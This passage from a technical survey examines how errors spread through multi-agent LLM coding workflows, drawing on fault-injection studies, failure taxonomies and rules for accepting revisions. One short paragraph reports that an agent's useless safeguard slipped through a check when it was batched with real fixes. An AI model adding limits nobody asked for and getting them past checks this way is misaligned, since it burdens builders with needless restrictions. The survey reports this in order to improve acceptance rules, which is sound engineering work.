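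A separate set of runs with the models in different orders helps to estimate how much of the fall is real. GPT-5.3's answers scored about 0.42 when it came first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last, depending on the order of the other two models. Its factual accuracy was about the same in both positions. Somewhat more than half of the reported fall therefore seems to come from having earlier answers to work with, and the rest from the choice of the last model.

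### Planting a known error

Counting changes shows where programs break, but not which earlier output was responsible. To trace the cause, researchers use fault injection, which means planting an error at a known place and comparing the run with an otherwise identical one. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2025) and *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng et al., 2026) use controlled faults to test how robust agent teams are. Yu and colleagues use measurements of individual agents to try to predict how much of an error will reach the end of a workflow, a method they call REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

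REPA uses pairs of runs with the same question, model and workflow. In one run of each pair, a small edit introduces an error, such as a changed date or name. A language model acting as observer then compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input differs and how much its output differs. It scores four kinds of error separately: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance to the task.

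From many such pairs, the method estimates two maps for each agent. The input map describes how the original error and the differences in upstream messages combine into a difference in the agent's input. The response map describes how much of that difference reappears in the agent's output. It would be stronger for an agent that copies what it reads than for one that works out its own answer from the task.

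To predict the effect of a new error, REPA applies the maps in the order the agents run, and feeds each predicted output into the next agent's input map. The following table shows this calculation for the team of four from the "banana" example, with invented numbers and only one kind of error. The planted error makes the planner's input differ by 0.50.

| Agent | Difference in its input | Share passed on | Difference in its output |
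|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Programmer | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Test writer | 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Debugger | 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

The programmer has the task in its context and passes on little of the error, while the test writer depends on the plan and passes on most of it. More than three quarters of the difference in the debugger's input comes through the tests, so in this example improving the test writer would make more sense than improving the programmer.

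With four kinds of error, each share becomes a matrix, because one kind can turn into another. If the workflow has a feedback loop, REPA treats each call as a separate agent, which turns the loop into a finite chain. Multiplying the matrices along each route from the error to the final output, then adding the products for all routes, gives the error's total effect.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team. The main tasks came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Across conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 for the three models. A direct regression from the planted error to the final output, which ignores the agents in between, reached only 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36. On a wider set of ten knowledge and reasoning settings, REPA's correlation averaged 0.81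 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

REPA is better at ranking effects than at predicting their size, so it is more useful for deciding which agent to examine first than for estimating how many answers an error will spoil. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. The observer's instructions included information about the planted error, which the observer was supposed to ignore. If it didn't, its scores could have followed the planted error more closely than the texts did.

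### One agent misled, or all of them

In the same experiments, Yu and colleagues made a simpler comparison that may matter more to people building workflows. They put a factual error either into the task input that several agents share or into the input of a single agent. Averaged over the six kinds of team, the error in the shared input lowered final accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error in a single agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4.

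The largest model was the most accurate when there were no errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points of accuracy when the error was in the shared input. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh but only from 34% to 28% in a team with feedback rounds.

When only one agent reads the false statement, the others still have the true one, and their messages can outweigh or correct the mistake. When the error is in the shared input, no agent has the true version to check it against, as when a whole team follows a misread plan. The figures come from question-answering tasks, so they don't carry over to code. But a builder can run the same experiment with a code-writing team by altering a requirement in the task description that everyone reads in one run, and only in the planner's copy in another.

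REPA can also trace a bad result back to the agent that caused it. To test this, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent by making it return only a placeholder, then looked for the agent whose output had worsened by more than its inputs could explain. This identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent that had changed most. In a related test, they disabled one or two agents and could repair only one. Repairing the agent that the method selected raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, almost matching the undamaged team's 32%.

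A placeholder is much easier to notice than a plausible but wrong plan, so success would probably be lower with realistic errors. The method also needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which is available in an experiment but usually not when a workflow fails on a new task.

### When errors shrink and when they grow

The hallucination scores fell along the chain, yet an error in a shared input made up to a third of a team's answers wrong. The two studies differ in several ways, and neither tested these differences separately, so any explanation for the contrasting results is partly guesswork.

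The most likely condition is whether later agents can get correct information from somewhere else. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, every agent saw the original question and could use its own general knowledge. Hallucination scores were lowest for photosynthesis and DNA, which are well-documented topics with clear facts, and highest for black holes and the Roman Empire. In HotpotQA, the answer depends on the supplied documents, so an agent that reads an altered document may have nothing to compare it with. A tester that sees only a misread plan may also have nothing to compare it with.

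Results also depend on what counts as an improvement. Deleting a doubtful sentence can make a written answer more reliable, whereas a class with a method deleted fails its tests. Measures that reward caution therefore tend to show errors shrinking, while pass@1 counts a nearly correct program as a failure. Two measures can give very different results, as in ClassEval with Claude, where many more methods passed but hardly any more classes did.

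Finally, the recursion predicts that the same reviser can help a weak draft and harm a strong one. A chain that runs from the least reliable model to the most reliable has the best chance of improving, whereas a team whose first programmer is usually right can easily lose accuracy. Whether revision raises or lowers accuracy on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another set where first drafts are much better.

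### Which outputs matter in a code-writing team

The most detailed fault-injection experiment on code is CAM. Lyu and colleagues worked mainly with MetaGPT, a widely used code-writing team whose agents pass on structured documents. They divided these documents into 12 parts, including the restated task, the data structures, the implementation approach and the list of required packages. For problems that MetaGPT had solved, they had a language model replace one part with a plausible but wrong version. They counted the part as important for a problem if the final program then failed.

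Often the error did not break the program, because later agents worked around it. The method then tries combinations of two to five altered parts and looks for the smallest ones that break the program. Each part in such a combination of k parts scores 1/k² for that problem, so each part of a breaking pair scores 1/4, while a part that breaks the program by itself scores 1. Finally, the method averages each part's scores over all problems.

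The restated task and the data structures ranked among the five most important parts in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark, and the implementation approach did so in 10. The list of files and the notes on shared knowledge never ranked in the top five. Importance was spread more evenly on difficult competition problems, where the program seems to depend on many parts at once. The rankings closely matched those of human annotators.

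An error in the restated task almost always caused failure on its own. In contrast, in 78.8% of the breaking combinations that included an error in the choice of programming language, at least one other part also had to be wrong. Lyu and colleagues conclude that builders should check whether intermediate outputs fit together, as well as whether each one looks right. The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. Every part in these combinations contained a planted error, so the result shows that some errors cause failure only in combination with others, not that correct parts can be incompatible.

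The ranking also helped with repair. In runs that had failed on their own, the researchers clarified and expanded three of the 12 parts, then reran the rest of the workflow. Revising the three parts ranked most important fixed 73.6% of the failures, compared with 36.6% for the three written first and 27.8% for three chosen at random. So the earliest output is not necessarily the best one to correct. Much of this improvement was done by hand, though, and an automatic reviser might do less well.

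The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, are several generations old. Lyu and colleagues found that the ranking differed even among these models, with data structures more important for the two that specialise in code. The method is therefore more likely than the ranking to apply to current models.

### Labelling failed runs

Once measurements show that a workflow loses correct programs, someone has to read the records of failed runs. Labelling the failures from a fixed set lets them count causes and compare versions of the workflow. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known set, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Kim and colleagues summarise it as 14 failure modes, grouped into specification problems, misalignment between agents and verification failures. MAST's annotators agreed well, with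 a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The "banana" run could receive a label from each of the three groups. The planner misread the specification. The programmer and the test writer then worked from different readings, and neither noticed. The workflow accepted a wrong program because the program passed a wrong test. A builder could not tell from a count of labels alone which of these failures to fix.

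Labels are more useful when they point to a specific change. Jha and colleagues applied MAST to their diagnostic agents and found that the agents abandoned plans, repeated tool calls and made syntax errors, so they moved control of the investigation from the language model to ordinary code. Kim and colleagues used their own categories, which build on MAST, and found that how a team is organized affects which errors it makes. Centralized teams omitted needed context less often than single agents, while hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%.

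The best way to test a supposed cause of failure is to correct it and rerun the workflow. Lyu and colleagues did this by hand for 100 failed MetaGPT runs. They attributed 83 failures to a flawed intermediate output, 12 to reaching the iteration limit without a solution, and 5 to stopping too early. Correcting the flawed output fixed 78 of the 83. This is strong evidence that the flawed outputs contributed to the failures, although a person correcting an output may also add insight that was missing from the agents' work.

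A language model can read runs faster than a person can, but it may misjudge which outputs caused a failure. When Lyu and colleagues asked models to name those outputs, the best of them, GPT-4o, agreed with the human annotators in only 41% of cases. Current models would probably do better, but a builder should still label a few dozen runs by hand first and check how often the model agrees.

Successful runs need labels too. If agents repeat tool calls in 40% of failed runs and 38% of successful ones, the repetition wastes money but probably doesn't explain many failures. The comparison can mislead when the label is incorrect verification. If a workflow submits only programs that its check has accepted, every wrong submission involves a false accept and no correct one does, whatever caused the original error. The false accept shows that the check missed the error, but a builder still needs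 the earlier measurements to find where the error began.

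## Deciding which revisions to accept

A builder who finds that a debugger breaks too many correct programs can replace it, remove it, or keep it and accept only some of its revisions. Yu and colleagues (not the researchers behind REPA) tried the last option with ChipMATE, the chip-design system mentioned at the start. They scored one agent alone, then the team of agents under the accept-all rule, then the team with a rule that reverts bad revisions.

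### How ChipMATE works

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog. In industry, a second engineer often writes a reference model, a Python or C++ program that predicts the circuit's outputs at every clock cycle. The two engineers compare outputs without assuming that either version is right. When the outputs differ, they look for the bug and fix it in whichever version contains it.

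ChipMATE uses small language models for two agents. One writes Verilog and the other writes a Python model, both from the same plain-language description, and neither sees the other's code. A comparison tool runs both programs on 1,000 random inputs. If the outputs differ, each agent receives a report showing the first clock cycle where they diverge and the inputs and outputs around it, and can then revise its own program. The workflow keeps a revision only if it strictly raises the match rate. Otherwise, the agent reverts to its last accepted version. The loop ends when the outputs agree or the turns run out.

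The following sketch simplifies the loop by having each agent write one candidate per turn instead of several, and by evaluating the two revisions as a pair. A builder could also test each revision against the partner agent's old program.

```
verilog, python = first drafts, written separately
best = matches(verilog, python)          # out of 1,000 random inputs

repeat until best == 1000 or no turns are left:
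    report = describe_mismatches(verilog, python)
    new_verilog = revise(verilog, report)
    new_python  = revise(python, report)
    score = matches(new_verilog, new_python)
    if score > best:                     # strictly better: accept
        verilog, python, best = new_verilog, new_python, score
    # otherwise both agents keep their last accepted versions

submit verilog
```

With invented match counts and a limit of four turns, a run could go like this:

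| Turn | Matches before | Matches after revision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 820 | accept |
| 2 | 820 | 710 | revert |
| 3 | 820 | 820 | revert |
| 4 | 820 | 960 | accept |

The second turn produces a worse pair, so the agents return to the one that matched 820 times and start the third turn from there. The third revision makes no measurable difference, and the agents reject it too under the strict rule. The workflow then submits a circuit whose output still differs from its reference model's on 40 inputs.

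### What backtracking added, and what training added

The main test used VerilogEval v2. VerilogEval consists of 156 tasks that range from basic logic gates to complex state machines (*VeriInteresting*, 2026). A design counts as correct if, on a fixed set of inputs, its simulated outputs match those of a reference solution that the agents never see.

Across two model sizes (4 and 9 billion parameters), the team under the accept-all rule scored 11.6 to 14.3 points lower on pass@1 than the Verilog agent alone, a loss of about 18 to 22 of the 156 tasks. Backtracking raised the team's score by 16 to 18.6 points, putting it 4.3 to 4.4 points, or about seven tasks, above the single agent.

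The loss is larger than it may look, because a loop that stops on agreement revises a correct circuit only when the Python model disagrees with it, which should usually mean the Python model is wrong. The smaller Python agent fails 22.4% of these tasks on its own. If the accept-all version also stopped on agreement, a net loss of at least 11.6 points means the team damaged roughly half or more of the correct circuits that were open to revision. This estimate is rough because Yu and colleagues did not report damaged and repaired circuits separately.

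Most of ChipMATE's total improvement comes from training.

| VerilogEval v2, pass@1 | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Verilog agent, trained alone | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Team with backtracking, trained together | 75.0% | 80.1% |

Training the Verilog agent on its own added more than 25 points at both model sizes. The last row combines the effects of backtracking and a further stage that trained the two agents together. For the smaller model, subtracting the 4.3 or 4.4 points due to the workflow leaves about 3 for joint training. For the larger model, only about half a point remains, although Yu and colleagues report that every reinforcement-learning stage added at least 1.4 points. The published figures are therefore slightly inconsistent, and the split is only approximate.

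The trained team does more than pick the best of several attempts by the Verilog agent. On VerilogEval, both teams solve more tasks with one submission than their Verilog agents do in five attempts (75.0% against 71.8% for the smaller model). On CVDP, a harder benchmark, the smaller model's team solves fewer tasks with one submission than its Verilog agent does in five attempts (32.1% against 39.2%).

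Yu and colleagues also varied both the number of turns and the number of candidates per turn from one to five, using the smaller trained team. Three turns with three candidates did best, at 75.6%. This is the default setting, and it scored 75.0% in the main results, so differences of half a point between settings mean little.

Adding turns or candidates did not always improve accuracy. The match rate of the accepted pair can never fall as turns are added, so if the dips in accuracy are not just noise, some revisions must have raised the match rate while breaking the circuit. Extra candidates also create more pairs to choose from, and so more chances for two wrong programs to agree.

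### A team between its two members

On all four benchmarks, the team scored above its Verilog agent and below its Python agent. These are the pass@1 figures for the smaller models:

| Benchmark | Verilog agent | Team | Python agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 67.4% | 75.0% | 77.6% |
| RTLLM v2 | 68.0% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| ChipBench-SC | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| CVDP cid03 | 24.7% | 32.1% | 34.2% |

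The team is still useful because a chip needs Verilog, which the Python agent can't supply. According to Yu and colleagues, the Python agent's accuracy sets the upper bound for the whole workflow. The method doesn't make this a strict limit, since the team could beat both agents if they failed on different tasks and corrected each other. The results suggest that the stronger agent mostly corrects the weaker one, so a builder with a similar design would probably gain most by improving the reference model.

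### Agreement is not correctness

A mismatch shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. One of ChipMATE's example tasks is to design a circuit that counts the ones in a three-bit input. Suppose the Verilog agent writes a correct circuit but the Python agent's program leaves out the third bit. The outputs then differ whenever the third bit is one, which is about half the time, so they match on roughly 500 of 1,000 inputs.

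The match count rises to 1,000 if the Python agent corrects its mistake, but also if the Verilog agent adopts the mistake and ignores the third bit too. The rule accepts either change and the loop ends, so in the second case the workflow submits a wrong circuit in place of the correct one it started with. If each agent adopts the other's answer in the same turn, the count stays near 500 and the rule rejects both revisions, even though the Python program is now correct.

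The rule can also reject a good revision. If both programs are based on the same misreading of the task and only the Verilog agent corrects it, the match rate falls and the workflow restores the mistake. Yu and colleagues credit backtracking with "monotonic quality improvement across turns", but it guarantees only a rising match rate, and correctness may still fall.

Agents can copy each other's mistakes without seeing each other's code. The error report in the training prompts lists up to five mismatches, with both agents' output values. It labels the agent's own value "got" and its partner's "exp", presumably short for "expected", which could encourage the agent to treat its partner as the authority. The prompt counters this with a warning that either agent may be wrong and an instruction to change the code only if the agent thinks its own is at fault.

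Joint training also discourages false agreement. During training, unlike in normal use, the system can compare each program with a known right answer. The reward has three parts:

- A reward for the agent's own correctness has a weight of 10. A program that runs and has the right inputs and outputs scores 0.2 plus 0.8 times its pass rate.
- A bonus with a weight of 0.2 rewards resolving an earlier mismatch, but only if both agents now give the right output. If they agree on a wrong one, they don't get it.
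- A reward proportional to the match rate has a weight of 0.5.

The third part alone would reward the agents for agreeing on anything, but the weights prevent this. If the Verilog agent in the counting example copies the Python agent's mistake and its pass rate falls from 100% to 50%, its correctness reward drops from 10 to 6, while its match reward rises from 0.25 to 0.50. If the Python agent fixes the mistake instead, it gains 4 points for correctness, 0.25 for the match and possibly the bonus.

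This kind of training can make agents less likely to copy a mistake, but the acceptance rule still depends only on the match rate. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the finished team agrees on a wrong answer, which would show how much of the remaining error comes from the rule.

The ablation also covers only two small models, one benchmark and one kind of programming. Larger models may damage fewer correct programs, in which case backtracking would prevent less damage. The ablation compared accepting only strictly better revisions with accepting every revision. The filter did much better on these tasks, but the ablation didn't test whether a different filter would do better still.

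### Adding a check to the recursion

A builder can estimate whether a check is good enough for another workflow by adding two rates to the recursion that Yang and colleagues tested without a check. The first, s, is the probability that the check accepts a helpful change (a repair), and the second, f, is the probability that it accepts a harmful one (damage). The workflow reverts any change the check rejects.

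A correct program is now lost only if the step damages it and the check accepts the damage, which happens with probability df. A wrong program becomes correct only if the step repairs it and the check accepts the repair, with probability rs. Therefore

a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − df) + (1 − a(t))rs

Accuracy rises if the accepted repairs outnumber the accepted damage, so if (1 − a)rs > adf. Dividing both sides by s and by ad gives the condition

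f/s < r(1 − a)/(da)

In the earlier illustration, a was 0.70, d was 0.25 and r was 0.20, so the threshold is 0.06/0.175, or 0.34. The revision step lowers accuracy unless the check is at least about three times as likely to accept a helpful change as a harmful one.

The next table applies different checks to the same starting point. The first row is the accept-all rule.

| s | f | f/s | After one step | After three steps | Limit |
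|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.585 | 0.487 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.590 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.706 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.737 | 0.789 | 0.878 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.713 | 0.733 | 0.800 |

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, three steps raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.789, whereas accepting every revision lowers it to 0.487. A check that accepts half of the harmful changes only slows the decline. The cautious check in the last row rejects half of the repairs but still improves accuracy because it also blocks most of the harmful changes.

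The threshold gets stricter as programs improve. At an accuracy of 0.789 it is 0.21, and at 0.90 it is 0.09. If d and r stay the same, a check with f/s = 0.11 is good enough for a first draft that is right 70% of the time but too weak for one that is right 90% of the time.

The limit is rs/(rs + df), which is easier to interpret as odds. Under accept-all, the odds of a correct program settle at r/d, or 0.8 in the example. A check multiplies these odds by s/f. With s/f = 9, they become 7.2, or an accuracy of 0.878. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a related result for a single output, where acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is correct by the ratio of the check's acceptance rate for correct outputs to its rate for wrong ones. This holds over all candidates only if the check's errors are independent of the program's errors, and a check that inherits a misread plan breaks that condition.

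The recursion is also too simple for ChipMATE because it allows a wrong program to be repaired at any later step. In ChipMATE, the loop ends when two programs produce the same outputs, even if those outputs are wrong, so no later turn can repair those programs.

### When a check costs more than it saves

Checking revisions can give better results than keeping every first draft but worse results than accepting every revision. A check beats accepting every revision only if the damage it blocks, ad(1 − f), is larger than the repairs it blocks, (1 − a)r(1 − s).

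*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* compares these policies for single models that revise their own answers. It tests a learned gate that uses the first answer, including the model's confidence in it, to decide whether to request a revision. Unlike ChipMATE's rule, the gate acts before the revision exists, but it can make the same two kinds of mistake.

| Model and task | First answer | Always revise | With gate |
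|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, yes/no reading questions | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal reasoning | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama it added almost nothing, because the revisions already fixed 381 wrong answers and broke only 44 right ones. In the last row, the gate kept accuracy at its starting level and gave up a gain of more than 27 points. These results are exploratory, because the records don't show for every row that the gate was chosen without using the evaluation data. They are still a good reason to compare a check with both keeping the first draft and always accepting the revision.

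### AgentModernize and the latest version

*AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) gives a more dramatic example of what can happen when a workflow always keeps the latest revision. Its four agents turn old business software, written in languages such as COBOL, into Python services. The first agent extracts business rules from the old code, the second organises them into a specification, the third writes the new program, and the fourth tests it. If tests fail, the third agent tries to correct the program, up to three times.

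Each configuration ran three times with GPT-4o-mini on eight invented systems of 195 to 310 lines. Each score is the average share of hidden tests that the final program passed.

| System | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Order validation | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Billing disputes | 75.8% | 12.1% |
| Service activation | 0% | 0% |
| Circuit inventory | 0% | 25.0% |
| Fault escalation | 27.8% | 0% |
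| Contract renewal | 0% | 53.3% |
| Account migration | 0% | 43.6% |
| Bank transactions | 28.9% | 0% |
| Average | 23.9% | 23.0% |

Feedback changed the result for seven of the eight systems, although the averages suggest that it makes no difference. It worked where the first program had a small mistake, such as a wrong constant or a missing branch. Ahmed and Galib report that, on billing disputes, fixing two rules broke seven others. The score on bank transactions fell by fewer points, but no tests passed afterward. The result for fault escalation is less reliable because the three trials without feedback varied enormously.

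Ahmed and Galib conclude that the workflow should keep the best iteration instead of always applying the latest patch. They did not test this, but their table allows a rough estimate of the possible gain. Choosing the better of the two columns for each system would give an average of 39.1%, compared with 23.9% for never using feedback.

A real workflow would have to make that choice without the hidden tests. The fourth agent's own tests come from the extracted specification, which captured an average of 92.3% of the intended rules. They might usually identify the best version, but not always. But one of the intermediate versions could have been better than both the first and the last.

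With GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-codex, the pipeline did worse than a single prompt to the same model (15.3% against 19.6%, and 7.8% against 16.0%). Ahmed and Galib argue that stronger models write first drafts good enough for feedback to make them worse. That fits the recursion in principle, but both models scored below 20% with a single prompt, which leaves many errors to fix. Ahmed and Galib also didn't report these models' pipeline scores without feedback, so the earlier agents may have caused some of the loss.

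### Four acceptance rules

A workflow that keeps the best version may use it only as the final submission, while continuing to revise the latest version, or may also return to it before each new revision, as ChipMATE does. The rules also differ in how they handle tied scores.

| Rule | Next revision starts from | Workflow submits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | the newest version | the newest version | losing good work |
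| Best so far | the newest version | the highest-scoring version | spending calls on damaged drafts |
| Strictly better | the highest-scoring version, the older one in a tie | the same version | getting stuck |
| Equal or better | the highest-scoring version, the newer one in a tie | the same version | accepting damage that the score misses |

The submitted version can score lower than the first draft on the workflow's own check only under "latest". "Best so far" has another drawback for debugging, because the next call works on a damaged program even though a better one is available. Cheng and colleagues found that placing wrong drafts in the context made several models less likely to find the right answer.

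Ties are common in code generation because many programs get the same score on a small set of tests. In the "banana" example, the correct function and the "remove all" function both pass the three sample tests. If those were the only tests, the "strictly better" rule would keep the programmer's correct function and the "equal or better" rule would replace it. With the wrong test added, every rule in the table would lead the workflow to submit the wrong function.

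If the check gives only a pass or a fail, all failing versions tie. When nothing passes, a workflow that accepts only strictly better revisions therefore submits the first draft, as QualityFlow does, while one that also accepts equal revisions submits the last. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a coding agent that submits the last version. It submits a patch as soon as the patch passes a generated test, or the fifth revision if that still fails. Counting how many tests each version passes would let the agent submit the best failing version instead.

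There is nevertheless good reason to accept ties in some searches. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had language models write programs for mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of the current best program, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as high. Beck et al. accept ties to promote diversity, since a different program with the same score may be easier to improve.

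This simple method beat repeated sampling from the original program on circle packing, and its best run improved on all previously published results. On a second problem, Beck and colleagues tried more elaborate techniques, including keeping separate populations of programs and putting several good programs in one prompt, but none gave a significant advantage. Their score, however, directly measures what they want, since a valid packing with a larger sum is progress by definition. Passing more tests, or matching a partner more often, is only indirect evidence that a program is correct. Most code-generation workflows are therefore safer accepting only strictly better revisions by default, because a tie gives no reason to risk replacing a version that earlier checks have accepted.

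### Getting stuck

A strict rule rejects any revision that makes the result worse, even if it would allow a later revision to improve it. Suppose a program passes seven of ten tests and needs a different data structure to pass the rest. The first revision changes the structure and breaks four tests. A second revision would adapt the other functions so that the program passes all ten, but it never happens because the rule rejects the first.

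Simulated annealing, a classical optimisation method, deals with this by sometimes accepting a worse version. If the score drops by x, it accepts the revision with probability e^(−x/T), where T is called the "temperature". T falls over time, so the method becomes less likely to accept a drop of the same size.

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) compared annealing with the strictly-better rule, using Claude Opus 4.6 to propose the changes. One task was to improve rules for classifying breast tumours. At the start, annealing had a probability of about 0.85 of accepting a version that got one more of the 114 validation cases wrong. Averaged over three runs each, the strictly-better rule reached a test accuracy of 95.9% in 3.3 rounds, and annealing reached 94.1% in 6.7 rounds. On a second task, tuning a model that predicts income, the results were practically identical, but annealing needed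 about twice as many evaluations.

Li's explanation is that random changes need help to escape dead ends, whereas a language model proposes sensible changes from the outset, mostly within one region. An acceptance rule can't do much to find unconventional solutions that the model never proposes. Three runs per method are too few to detect small differences. Li also notes that annealing may still help on tasks with more dead ends or with models that know less about the task. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) also found that accepting worse moves had limited practical impact in its geometric search problems, and warns that doing so can mean abandoning a mediocre arrangement that lies on the way to the best one.

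Both results come from searches where each version is complete and has a meaningful score. There is more reason to keep a worse version when one change requires another. *TGR-EvoDAG* (2026) describes agents that modify a recommendation system whose later stages depend on the earlier ones. If a change to an early stage lowers the score, the workflow can keep that version, mark it as needing adaptation, and require the next change to adjust a later stage. It permanently discards a version only after a collapse, such as code that doesn't run.

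A workflow can also limit how long it keeps a worse result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrites an agent's instructions. When a rewrite causes new failures, the system diagnoses them and requests a repair that keeps the original improvement. After three failed attempts, it restores the last good version. A limit like this would leave time for the second revision of the program that needs a new data structure, without risking the original seven tests.

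Another remedy is to keep the strict rule but change the request once progress stops. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026), attempts normally start from the best program. If an attempt fails to improve on it, the next one must use a substantially different algorithm, and the model sees a description of the best program's approach but not its code. The best program remains available, so an unsuccessful attempt wastes only the model calls it used. For ordinary debugging, a builder can start with the strict rule, record how often runs stop improving before they pass, and add one of these remedies only if that happens frequently.

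### Scores that change by chance

Accepting a revision only if it is "strictly better" assumes that a higher score reflects a real difference. This is usually safe when the same fixed tests run on two deterministic programs, but less safe when the test inputs are random or a language model does the scoring.

Suppose a workflow like ChipMATE drew 1,000 new random inputs each turn, and two programs agreed on 82% of all possible inputs. The number of matches would vary from turn to turn with a standard deviation of about 12. Even if neither agent changed anything, the new count would be higher than the old one almost half the time. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs removes most of this problem and takes little extra computation.

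*PACE* (2026) measured how noise affects agents that modify themselves. When agents kept every change that raised their score, they accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these were not improvements when the researchers rescored them with the model's randomness switched off. Statistical tests accepted fewer than one change per run. The needless changes lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but caused no net loss for the largest.

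Requiring more evidence filters out more useless changes, but it also rejects more good ones. *ScienceClaw* (2026) calculates this trade-off for a simple case with two test tasks. Suppose a change has no real effect, but makes each task look better 10% of the time and worse 10% of the time. It passes an "any improvement" rule with probability 0.17, but if both tasks must improve, the probability falls to 0.01. For a useful change that improves each task half the time and harms it 10% of the time, the same stricter rule lowers the probability of acceptance from 0.65 to 0.25.

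The problem gets worse when a workflow generates several candidates and keeps the best. If ten equally good candidates are each right 70% of the time and the workflow scores them independently on 100 tasks, the highest score will be about 77% on average. Comparing that score with the old version's 70% suggests an improvement that doesn't exist. One of the rules in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) avoids this by using half of the tasks to choose a candidate and the other half to decide whether to accept it. *Veritas* (2026) also reports a move to a stricter acceptance rule. Its 32-round improvement loop ran without a significance test, while the stricter rule requires one and a second run that confirms the gain.

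Finally, when a large revision gets a single score, its good edits can outweigh a bad one, so the bad edit is accepted too. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), a strict rule rejected a useless safeguard when an agent proposed it alone. In 2 of 60 runs, the same safeguard was accepted in a batch with real fixes, and it then stayed. The same problem arises when a debugger fixes two failures and rewrites an unrelated function in one revision. Asking for one change at a time, or testing the edits separately, lets the workflow keep the fixes and reject the rest.

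## Choosing the check

In the earlier example, revision was worthwhile only if the check was at least about three times as likely to accept a helpful change as a harmful one. Checks differ greatly in how well they separate the two, mainly because some add information that the writer of the program lacked. A test whose correct answer comes from outside the workflow adds such information, while a second opinion from a similar model may add very little. The table lists checks from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

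| Check | Catches | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | invalid code | wrong behaviour | a compiler |
| Running trusted tests | wrong results on the tested inputs | wrong results on other inputs | right answers from outside the workflow |
| Comparing independent versions | mistakes in one version | mistakes that the versions share | a second program and many inputs |
| Running model-written tests | crashes, and wrong results where the test is right | misreadings that program and tests share | a way to live with wrong tests |
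| Simulating execution in a model's reasoning | wrong results on known examples | the same as the examples miss, plus tracing slips | expected results and short programs |
| Asking a model if the code looks right | obvious faults | plausible wrong programs | one more call |

Compiling comes first because it takes little compute and a compiler's rejection is almost always right, although its acceptance is only weak evidence that the code works. *HDLFORGE* (2026), a system that writes Verilog, compiles every candidate, runs short "smoke" tests on those that compile, and fully tests only the best one.

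*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on security software, ranks machine-checked proof above every kind of test because a proof covers all inputs. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification. If the specification were "remove all", a prover would accept the wrong function from the "banana" example and reject the right one.

### Trusted tests and repeated attempts

A trusted test can prove a program wrong, but passing it shows only that the program is right on that input. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws"), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task, kept those that passed the benchmark's own tests, and ran these on a much larger test suite. Passing programs from weaker models failed the larger suite more often. For a task that asked for the positive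 numbers in a list, one program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Many workflows retry until a program passes. On any one problem, retrying doesn't change the chance that an accepted program is correct. Across many problems that chance falls, because the easy problems finish early and the hard ones keep producing wrong candidates. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.90 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.05. The tests accept every correct program and one wrong program in ten. Out of 10,000 problems, the workflow submits the following numbers of programs on average:

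| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,750 | 525 | 4,225 |
| 2 | 5,369 | 936 | 4,433 |
| 3 | 5,588 | 1,283 | 4,305 |
| 10 | 6,309 | 2,647 | 3,662 |
| Unlimited | 6,669 | 3,331 | 3,338 |

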